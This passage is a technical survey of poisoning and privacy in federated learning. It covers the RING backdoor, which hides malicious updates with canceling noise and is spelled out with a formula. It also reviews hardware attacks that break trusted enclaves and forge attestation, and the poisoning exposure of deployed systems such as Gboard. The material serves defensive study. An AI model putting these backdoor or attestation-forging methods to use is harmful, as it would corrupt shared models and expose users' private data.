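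With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, people report the truth 55 percent of the time, and the server multiplies the average report by ten. A malicious person who always reports +1 therefore has as much influence as ten honest people who hold +1. If 1 percent of participants do this, they add 0.1 to the estimated average, compared with 0.01 if they only lied about their data and then randomized their reports as instructed.

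Cheu and colleagues extend this to averages of gradients. For $m$ malicious clients out of $n$, the unavoidable error is proportional to $m/(\varepsilon n)$, whereas malicious clients that only falsify their data change the average by about $m/n$. Once the malicious share is comparable to $\varepsilon$, no protocol of this kind can guarantee a useful average. The theorem applies when clients don't react to one another's messages, so it covers a single round of averaging but not a whole training run.

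The best protocols keep the attackers' advantage in gradient averaging close to this limit. Cheu and colleagues recommend that operators make sure clients randomize correctly, for example through software attestation, or use cryptographic protocols that imitate a trusted server.

### A trimmed mean on noisy updates

Noise can help even attackers who don't exploit it, if it disrupts a robust aggregation rule. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) combined local noise with the trimmed mean. Each of 20 simulated institutions clipped its update to length 3 and added Gaussian noise. The server then discarded the highest and lowest 30 percent of values for each parameter. Five malicious clients reversed and doubled their honest updates.

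| Method | Accuracy | F1 score for the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain averaging | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Clipping, noise and plain averaging | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean without noise | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Clipping, noise and trimmed mean | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The combined defense had a higher F1 score than plain averaging. The F1 score combines how many of the rare cases the model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. But the combined defense was less accurate than a model that always chose the common class, which would be right about 70 percent of the time because that class makes up that share of the records.

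When Nayak varied the noise, the trimmed mean's advantage began to disappear below an $\varepsilon$ of about 10. The paper's formula equates this to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.19 times the clipping bound, close to the 0.2 in the main test. The formula assumes that each client takes part in only one of every 20 rounds, but the algorithm includes every client in every round. Without that assumption, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 200 for the same noise. The defense can therefore fail at noise levels far too low to give clients much privacy.

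In a separate test, the trimmed mean broke down when about 30 percent of clients were malicious, which is the share of values it discards at each end. That test appears to have used no noise, so the combined defense may fail with fewer malicious clients. The study is weak evidence for real systems because it tested one attack on one synthetic dataset. But its main result fits the theorem by Guerraoui and colleagues, which shows that noise makes honest updates too different from one another for the known robustness proofs to apply.

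A trusted server can avoid this problem by adding the noise after computing the trimmed mean. But Xiang and colleagues point out that one client can often change the output of a robust rule more than it could a plain average, so hiding that client's contribution takes more noise.

### Backdoors hidden in the expected noise

Attackers can also make their updates look noisy while keeping the backdoor intact. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues present an attack called RING, in which malicious clients add noise that cancels between them. Each client $j$ in a group of $m$ draws a random vector $z_j$ and adds

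$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

to its backdoored update. These vectors sum to zero. For example, two attackers with a backdoored update of 2 each might draw 9 and 1. The average is 5, so they add 4 and −4 and send 6 and −2. The messages look unrelated, but they still add up to 4.

Li and colleagues tested the RING attack on three image datasets and one set of tweets, against six defenses that inspect each client's update. In each round, 30 of 120 clients took part, six of them malicious, and honest clients added local noise to protect individual records. RING succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 57.5 percent for attackers who added the required noise and 51.9 percent for attackers who added none.

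The table shows the backdoor's success on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 5$.

| Defense | Required noise | No noise | Canceling noise (RING) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum (selecting several updates) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

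Krum kept 98 percent of the noiseless malicious updates but only 42 percent of the honest ones, which matches the calculation in the previous section. FLAME and DeepSight flagged the missing noise as suspicious, but RING evaded both.

In the first row, local noise also did little to stop the backdoor, even when attackers added it as required. By contrast, Naseri and colleagues found a success rate of only 35 percent on digits, even with a larger share of attackers (30 percent). Their trigger was a single pixel, while Li and colleagues used a white square of 8 by 8 pixels, which is probably easier for a model to learn. The two studies also used different noise levels and training settings.

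RING relies on the honest clients' noise to hide its malicious updates. On the digits, raising $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 10 reduced the noise enough for Krum, FLAME and FreqFed to bring the attack's success below 15 percent. Lowering the clipping bound from 10 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 5$ had a similar effect with these three defenses. The noise is proportional to the bound, so it shrank too, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

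The attack also needs enough participants. MESAS held the success rate on digits to 4 percent with two attackers, whose added vectors are exact opposites, but the rate rose to 93 percent with four. Li and colleagues tested several countermeasures, but each reduced accuracy or privacy.

Attackers wouldn't need RING under secure aggregation, because the server couldn't compare messages, and malicious clients who left out their noise would contribute the same total as clients whose noise cancels. The row without a defense is therefore the closest match to secure aggregation without input checks. If clients add their noise before a norm check, the check has to be so loose that attackers could send larger backdoored updates than the clipped ones in this experiment.

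## Robust aggregation inside trusted hardware

The theorems with the smallest error bounds for combining privacy with robustness assume a server that every client trusts with its update. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide such a server on a machine whose operator the clients don't trust. Clients then have to trust the chip maker, the published code, and anyone with physical access to the machine.

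### One round in a TEE

Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, describe a full round using Intel SGX. SGX reserves an encrypted region of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's operating system can't read. Before training starts, each client checks the enclave through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's code and initial memory, known as the measurement.
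2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that Intel vouches for.
3. The client verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the code it expects. If either check fails, it refuses to join.
4. In the same exchange, the client and the enclave agree on an encryption key that the operator doesn't learn.

In each round, the enclave picks the cohort at random. The clients encrypt their updates and send them to the server, which forwards them to the enclave. The enclave decrypts them, confirms that each sender belongs to the cohort, combines the updates and releases only the result. With the updates 4, 7 and 60 from the earlier example, an enclave that computes the median releases 7, while one that clips updates to 33 and averages them releases 14.7.

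The enclave has to pick the cohort itself because an operator who chose it could group one honest client with accomplices. It must also refuse to process a round twice. If clients A, B and C send updates of 4, 7 and 5, an operator who could rerun the round without C would get sums of 16 and 11, and the difference is C's update. Kato and colleagues also suggest that the enclave sign each new model, so that clients can reject a version that the operator has altered for them.

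Aggregating inside an enclave removes most of the work for clients. They need no masks, range proofs or committee, and a client can disconnect as soon as it has sent its update. The enclave can also apply a robust rule to the exact updates and then add noise, as the trusted server in ByzULDP does.

Attestation lets a client verify only which code is running. Somebody has to read that code, confirm that it applies the promised rule and noise, and check that it produces the expected measurement. Kato and colleagues note that the source code must therefore be public.

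A TEE also doesn't stop clients from sending poisoned updates. In *FLATEE*, Mondal, More and colleagues (2021) proposed TEEs as a faster replacement for cryptographic protocols, but acknowledged that their system doesn't natively solve data poisoning. Running a norm bound in an enclave doesn't stop backdoors that would pass the same bound on an ordinary server.

### Krum in 96 megabytes

On most machines of the time, SGX gave programs only about 96 megabytes of protected memory. An update with a million 4-byte entries takes up 4 megabytes, so 24 of them fill the enclave. Beyond that, the processor has to encrypt data and move it in and out of protected memory, which is slow. Averaging requires only a running total and one update in memory at a time, but Krum has to compare every pair of updates.

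*SEAR* (2022) ran robust aggregation in SGX and had to work within this limit. Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, moved the distance calculations for Multi-Krum out of the enclave to two ordinary graphics processors (GPUs). To hide the updates from the GPUs, the enclave draws a noise vector $R_i$ for each update $u_i$ and sends $u_i + R_i$ to one GPU and $u_i - R_i$ to the other. Each GPU computes the squared distances between the vectors it receives, and the enclave adds the two results:

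$$\lVert (u_i + R_i) - (u_j + R_j) \rVert^2 + \lVert (u_i - R_i) - (u_j - R_j) \rVert^2 = 2\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 + 2\lVert R_i - R_j \rVert^2$$

The enclave chooses noise vectors that are all equally far apart, so the last term is the same for every pair and doesn't affect which updates Krum selects. For example, take the updates (3, 1) and (5, 0) with the noise vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10). The first GPU gets (13, 1) and (5, 10), whose squared distance is 145. The second gets (−7, 1) and (5, −10), whose squared distance is 265. Subtracting 400 for the noise from the total of 410 and halving the rest gives 5, the true squared distance.

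In tests with 64 clients and image classifiers, this was more than six times faster than computing the distances in the enclave. Training on the clients' devices took up most of the time in each round.

The privacy of this design depends on nobody combining the two GPUs' data. Adding (13, 1) and (−7, 1) gives (6, 2), which is twice the first update. Hashemi and colleagues assume the GPUs don't collude, but in their tests both were in the same server. An operator who controls that server could read both, so the assumption is much harder to justify here than for two independent organizations.

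### Memory addresses that reveal labels

Encryption hides the data that an enclave writes to memory but not the addresses it writes to. The addresses are harmless when clients send full updates, because the enclave adds the updates by going through every position in the same order. But to save bandwidth, clients often send only their largest entries and the positions of those entries. The enclave then modifies the running total only at those positions, so an operator who observes the addresses learns which parameters each client changed most.

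Kato and colleagues used this to infer the labels in clients' data, which in a medical model could be diagnoses. Their attacker takes some test examples of each label and computes which parameters change most when the current model trains on them. It then looks for the labels whose parameters best match those in the client's update.

The main tests lasted at most three rounds, with a tenth of the 1,000 clients taking part in each. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos with 100 labels, each client had photos from two labels. When clients sent the largest 1.25 percent of entries, the attacker identified the labels with an accuracy of about 90 percent or more. At 0.3 percent, the attacker was almost always right. On handwritten digits, ten test examples per label were enough. The attack still worked when the attacker could see only which 64-byte block of memory the enclave accessed, which known attacks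 on SGX can reveal.

SparseFed, which also applies only the largest changes, avoids this leak because the server selects them after averaging full updates.

The enclave can prevent the leak by making its memory accesses independent of the data. The simplest way is to rewrite the whole running total for every entry, changing the value at only one position. With 100 clients, 10,000 entries from each and a million parameters, this takes a trillion steps.

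OLIVE's faster method sorts the entries instead. Suppose a model has four parameters, and two clients send the values 5 and 3, both for position 2. The enclave adds a zero for every position and sorts everything by position:

| Step | Position and value |
|---|---|
| Sort | (1, 0) (2, 0) (2, 3) (2, 5) (3, 0) (4, 0) |
| Add up neighbors with the same position | (1, 0) – – (2, 8) (3, 0) (4, 0) |
| Sort again and keep the first four | (1, 0) (2, 8) (3, 0) (4, 0) |

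The enclave sorts with a fixed sequence of comparisons and overwrites the used entries with dummies, so an observer sees the same memory accesses whatever the clients sent. For the model with a million parameters, the two sorts take about 480 million comparisons, while unprotected aggregation takes a million additions. In the tests, aggregation at this size still took only a few seconds, about a tenth as long as the simplest method.

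Sorting is slow when the data doesn't fit in the enclave. In one test, the entries needed 122 megabytes and aggregation took 290 seconds. Processing the clients in groups of about 100 cut the time to ten seconds.

Robust rules must also hide their memory access patterns, although Kato and colleagues studied only averaging. A careless implementation of Krum, for example, would reveal which clients it selected. Clipping reads every entry in order, so it is easy to protect. A median can use the same fixed sequence of comparisons as under MPC, but inside a TEE each comparison takes only a few processor instructions.

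### More memory, weaker encryption

Newer server processors have largely removed the memory limit. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, called confidential virtual machines, and a server version of SGX supports much larger enclaves. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that the change was meant to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. One terabyte holds about 250,000 updates with a million entries each. Some GPUs now have a confidential mode too, starting with NVIDIA's H100 in 2023, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. A server could compute Krum's distances on such a GPU without the masks that Hashemi and colleagues needed.

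To protect so much memory, the makers gave up two safeguards. First, the encryption became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory could therefore recognize repeated values, such as blocks of zeros in an update, which reveal the parameters that a client's data didn't affect. Second, the processor can't tell whether memory holds the latest value or an old one. Several recent attacks exploit these gaps.

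### Attacks on the memory

Attackers can observe or manipulate memory with an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that such access reveals an enclave's memory addresses, the information an attacker needs to infer labels from sparse updates. Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the price of the equipment at around $170,000, but the price has fallen sharply since then.

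BadRAM, an attack disclosed in December 2024, alters the chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor, so it doesn't need an interposer. According to heise's *BadRAM*, this lets an attacker replay old encrypted data and manipulate attestation on SEV-SNP, but on SGX and TDX it reveals only patterns of write accesses. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* reports that AMD released fixes.

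Battering RAM and WireTap followed in October 2025, both against servers with the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM affects SGX and SEV-SNP and redirects memory accesses using a module that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. WireTap only monitors memory traffic, building a dictionary of ciphertexts to work out what SGX has encrypted. Its equipment costs about $1,000, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Intel confirmed that attackers can use either method to target SGX's attestation keys.

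TEE.fail extended this approach to current DDR5 servers for less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

DDRop (September 2026) goes beyond listening on DDR5 by using an interposer that costs under $200 to silently drop writes, so the processor keeps reading old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a TDX machine's private memory and overwrote its launch measurement. An attacker-controlled machine could then pass as a trusted one. The researchers demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. SC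 Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

### Attacks without physical access

Other attacks need only control of the software on the host machine, which a cloud provider has by default. Several of them target SEV-SNP.

StackWarp lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. It affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD released most of the updates for it in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

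Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, uses malicious firmware to misdirect data inside an AMD processor while the processor sets up its protections. The setup fails, but the processor reports success. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* gives the attack's success rate as 100 percent. AMD responded with firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another way to misdirect the same kind of data, with similar results.

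*SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. The attack relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks.

| Attack | Technology affected | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP (SGX and TDX slightly) | Memory module or firmware | False attestation on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Interposer, under €50 | Reading and changing SGX memory |
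| WireTap | SGX | Interposer, about $1,000 | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Interposer, under $200, and host software | Reading memory and false attestation on TDX |
| StackWarp | SEV-SNP | Host software | Running code in the virtual machine |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Host firmware | Reading memory and false attestation |
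| Mior | SEV-SNP | Host software | Reading memory and false attestation |
| SKYFALL | SEV-SNP | Host software | Reading data from the virtual machine |

Attestation can also fail when the hardware works as intended. Attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, checks the software at the other end but not which machine is running it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can divert a client's connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

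### Who has access to the machine

Intel and AMD have treated the interposer attacks as outside the scope of their TEEs' protections. Intel repeated this position for DDR5 servers in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. But according to Chuang and colleagues, it has said that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

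Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat that enclaves are supposed to protect against. For federated learning, he is right if the operator owns the server, because clients want protection from the operator. An operator that rents the server from a cloud provider can't easily attach an interposer, but clients then rely on the provider not to attack the machine or help the operator do so. That is close to the assumption behind two-server protocols, with the cloud provider as the second organization.

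Clients can rely on the provider only if they know the machine is in its data center. After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began to verify the location of their TEEs or accept only specific processors. Intel says platform owners can use certificates during attestation to show which machines they control. Such checks address physical attacks, but a dishonest provider could still use a software attack that AMD hasn't fixed.

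### What a broken TEE exposes

If the operator can read the TEE's memory, it gets every client's update in plaintext. Secure aggregation with masks never reveals individual updates to the server, so a TEE failure is worse for clients than a leak from a sum. The robust aggregation rule still runs and protects the model against malicious clients as well as before.

An operator who can forge attestation can run any code. Clients would then encrypt their updates directly to the operator, who could read them and leave out the noise. The operator could also skip the robust rule or let in an accomplice's update, but one who wants a good model has little reason to. Forged attestation would therefore harm clients more than the operator, unless an intruder has taken over the server and wants to poison the model.

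An attacker who has the key that TEE.fail extracted from one machine can sign false reports for code that runs on any processor, without touching the server that clients believe they are using.

In OLIVE, the TEE keeps the same encryption key for a client throughout training, so an operator who records the encrypted messages and later extracts the keys could decrypt the updates from every round. Using new keys for each round and deleting the old ones would limit how many rounds the operator could decrypt.

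*Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* runs Krum, the trimmed mean and the median in TEEs on Secret Network, a blockchain whose validators all share one master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking a single enclave. They didn't attack the federated learning system, but anyone with the key can break the confidentiality that system depends on.

### Adding a cryptographic layer

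A second layer of protection could keep updates private even if the TEE fails. Ordinary masks don't work for this, because they would also keep the TEE from running a robust aggregation rule.

Splitting updates between several TEEs is more promising. Kato and colleagues mention two earlier systems in which each server sees only part of each update. Those systems accept a leak of less than 80 percent of the gradient, which is hard to defend when the positions alone can reveal labels. Secret shares would be safer because a single share reveals nothing about the update.

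Two organizations could run PINE's norm check in TEEs from different makers. PINE alone doesn't prevent either organization from falsifying the sum, but attestation would make this harder. An attacker who broke one of the TEEs could change the sum but would still see only random shares.

Clients could also use secure aggregation in small groups. An attacker who broke the TEE would then see only group sums of perhaps ten updates each, but one malicious client could still corrupt its whole group's sum.

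Both combinations lose some of the flexibility that makes a TEE attractive. Secret sharing makes Krum and the median slow again, and grouping clients prevents the TEE from singling out one client's update.

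## What deployed systems do

Large operators use secure aggregation, TEEs and two-server systems, but mainly to protect users' data. They defend against poisoning mostly by limiting how much each device can contribute.

### Gboard with secure aggregation

Google uses federated learning for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty language models with differential privacy. Only two of these, which predict the next word in US English and in Spanish for Spain, also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google had also launched a much smaller model with secure aggregation. That model has about 1,000 parameters and helps decide when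 to correct a typing error.

For the other language models, the server received individual updates. Zhang and colleagues write that it combines them immediately, without logging them or giving anyone access to them. Users have to trust Google's internal controls to ensure this, whereas with secure aggregation they have to trust the server to follow the protocol and enough other participants to be honest.

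In the published algorithms, each phone clips its own update, and the server adds the noise. Under secure aggregation, nothing stops a modified client from skipping the clipping. Honest entries lie between 0 and a maximum $v$, and the server adds up $n$ clients' entries modulo

$$M = nv + 1$$

The three-client example at the start used the same rule, with a modulus of 3 × 33 + 1 = 100. Just as C could produce any total from 0 to 99, one malicious phone can move any entry of the sum across its whole range. Gboard's cohorts had at least 6,500 phones, so a malicious phone could contribute 6,500 times the honest maximum.

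The noise in each round had a standard deviation of seven times the clipping bound. This would hide the influence of a phone that clips its update to the bound, but not of one that skips the clipping. The formal guarantee is also too weak to rule out poisoning. Several models have an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01, which allows even a single attacker who stays within the bound to multiply an outcome's probability by up to about 8,200.

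Google also tries to keep out fake clients by having each phone send a token that an internal service uses to check whether the client is genuine. This makes it harder to run a botnet of simulated phones, but a genuine phone can still train on false text. The token contains no device identifier and the server doesn't store it, so the server can't use it to recognize and ban a repeat offender.

Google researchers wrote most of the ACORN paper, but the 2023 accounts of Gboard don't mention using ACORN's proofs. Computing time is a likely obstacle. At the speed Bell and colleagues measured for ACORN-detect, a laptop would need about 12 minutes to generate a proof for one update to the smaller next-word models, which have 2.4 million parameters. A phone would need about three times as long. A proof for the 1,000-parameter correction model would probably take about a second.

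Some of Gboard's training populations are also small, because Google trains separate models for different languages and regions. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 830,000 phones were available for European Portuguese. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control 0.01 percent of a population, which here would be 83 phones and would cost about $2,100 at their price of $25 each. Over the model's 530 rounds, these phones would send about 345 updates. If every update respected the clipping bound $C$, the attackers could shift the averages by only about $0.05C$ in total. Large cohorts therefore offer considerable protection, but only if the clipping is enforced.

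### Google's move to TEEs

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that processes phones' uploads inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Each phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data. A key service, itself running in a TEE, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Google later added a public log of the policies and programs, so outsiders can check what could happen to the data without inspecting a phone.

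Google first used the new approach for simple statistics. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) reported using secure hardware to help Gboard learn new words without collecting rare or private ones. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced the technique under its current name. According to InfoQ (2025), the technique covers more than 900 languages and replaced a method in which phones added noise themselves.

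*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second use. A language model running in a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and the system releases a noisy total for each topic.

In these systems, the TEE limits how many categories one upload can affect and how much it can add to each. If the analyst doesn't set the limits, the system sets them at the 83rd percentile, which it estimates from a random sample of uploads. A single extreme value can't inflate these limits, as it could AlphaFL's average. But attackers who supply more than about 17 percent of the uploads could raise them. Because the estimate can be off by ten percentage points or more, a smaller share might sometimes be enough.

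Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent an attacker from injecting fake participants. The noise still protects honest users' privacy, but the totals can be wrong. If each upload can add at most 1 to a topic, 1,000 fake uploads can add up to 1,000.

### Training on uploaded text

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now trains Gboard models in TEEs too. Phones upload encrypted training data once and no longer compute updates.

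Because the program in the TEE computes every update, a malicious client can't write its own update, scale it up or skip the clipping. It can still upload false text. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, attackers who poisoned only their training data could plant backdoors on rare inputs despite clipping.

The new system also limits how often a phone takes part. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and needed 6,500 per round. Over 5,000 rounds, each phone took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, a phone could take part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. Under the new system, an attacker would need about 1,700 phones to place one upload among the 6,500 in every round.

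These benefits seem to be a side effect, since Daly and colleagues present the system as a way to improve privacy and speed up training. They mention model poisoning only when describing Intel's OpenFL, which can run training inside TEEs on the client side. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system performed about as well as the existing one on key measures such as typing speed. Training it used a third of the privacy budget and took three weeks instead of two months.

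A TEE could also run Krum or a median on the updates it computes, but Daly and colleagues don't describe any such rule. If Google added one to the training program, it would appear in the public log, where users could verify it and attackers could study it. Some parameters and some processing of individual users' data can remain secret, though.

The disadvantage is that a broken TEE now exposes what people typed, not just updates computed from it. The key service deletes its keys after a set period, but it gets the time from the operator, so users can't verify that it deletes them on schedule. Eichner and colleagues left physical attacks out of scope, partly because such attacks require "a very high degree of sophistication". That argument is weaker now that researchers have attacked current server memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. Those attacks affect both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel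 TDX. Daly and colleagues use both and acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations.

### Meta and Apple

Meta's Papaya system trains asynchronously. Phones compute updates whenever they are ready, and the server adds them to the model with different weights instead of waiting for a whole cohort to finish. Intel SGX enclaves help aggregate the updates.

According to Eichner and colleagues, Papaya's clients hide their updates with random masks and send the masks' encrypted seeds. If the enclave handles only the seeds and the server only the masked updates, neither can measure the length of an individual update. Enforcing a norm bound would then require either an additional proof or enclave access to the updates. This arrangement favors privacy, although an operator who broke the enclave could use the seeds to remove the masks. Eichner and colleagues also write that outsiders can't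 verify Papaya's privacy protections.

Meta has a separate system for simple statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024). Before a phone sends any data, it compares the enclave's code with a published hash and checks the enclave's settings. These checks protect the phone's owner, but Meta can't use them to tell whether the data is genuine.

Apple has used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard, according to Daly and colleagues. Eichner and colleagues write that Apple encrypts updates with new keys in each round, aggregates them in memory and applies differential privacy, but hasn't published the code for the phones or the server. Users therefore have to trust Apple to run the system as described.

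Three of the four researchers who developed PINE, the two-server norm check, work at Apple. Rothblum and colleagues present PINE as a defense against poisoning and call norm bounds effective against many realistic attacks. Their paper shows that Apple is interested in combining privacy with input checks, but it isn't evidence that iPhones use PINE.

### Prio for simple statistics

Prio's two-server approach has been used more widely for statistics than for training models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phones used it to report how exposure notifications were working. The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. The nonprofit now offers a similar service called Divvi Up, and Mozilla announced in 2023 that it would use Divvi Up for Firefox's usage statistics.

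Input checks work particularly well for this kind of data. Suppose each phone reports 1 if it displayed a warning and 0 if it didn't. Prio's proof stops a malicious phone from submitting 1,000. The phone can still report the wrong value, but that changes the count by only 1. Input checks work less well for model updates, because a valid update can still contain part of a backdoor.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been developing standards for such systems. Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions (VDAF) specify how servers check and add up secret-shared data, and the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) specifies how clients and servers exchange messages. In 2024, Rothblum and colleagues still described the work as a draft. That year's VDAF drafts included checks for counts, sums and histograms but none for Euclidean length, and PINE was a separate proposal.

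The table compares the systems. Its last column lists what users can't inspect or verify.

| System | Data | Privacy depends on | Limit on a malicious client | Hidden from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard with secure aggregation | Model updates | A server that follows the protocol | Each phone clips its own update | What the server runs |
| Gboard in TEEs | Training text | AMD or Intel hardware | The TEE clips updates | Some settings and data processing |
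| Google's TEE analytics | Counts and sums | AMD or Intel hardware | The TEE caps each upload | Some processing of single uploads |
| Papaya (training) | Model updates | Intel hardware | Unclear | What the server runs |
| Apple's federated learning | Model updates | Apple | Unclear | Client and server code |
| Prio systems | Counts and other statistics | Two servers that don't collude | A proof that the input is valid | Whether the servers pool their shares |

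### No publicly documented poisoning

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a production federated-learning system. Google's 2023 and 2026 papers on Gboard don't report one. But this is weak evidence that attacks haven't happened, because a successful backdoor leaves the model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, and an operator who sees only the sums of updates can't search individual updates for it.

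Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that someone has planted a backdoor in such a system. If the public would have had only a 5 percent chance of hearing about a backdoor, the lack of reports lowers our estimate to about 19 percent.

Investigating an attack afterwards is also difficult. Even if users noticed that a keyboard completed a certain phrase with an insult, Google couldn't trace the problem to a particular phone, because it doesn't keep individual updates. In the new system, Google can't read the uploads at all, and once the key service deletes its keys, no approved program can read them either. These limits protect honest users but also remove the evidence an investigator would need. A company that found a backdoor might also prefer to fix it quietly.

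The lack of reports is stronger evidence about attacks that ruin a model completely, because Google tests Gboard models on live users before releasing them widely. It would probably notice a large drop in quality, though it might not recognize the cause. Xu and colleagues report that one German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds, which they attribute to the method for choosing the clipping bound. An operator who saw only the sums could have trouble telling such a failure from sabotage.
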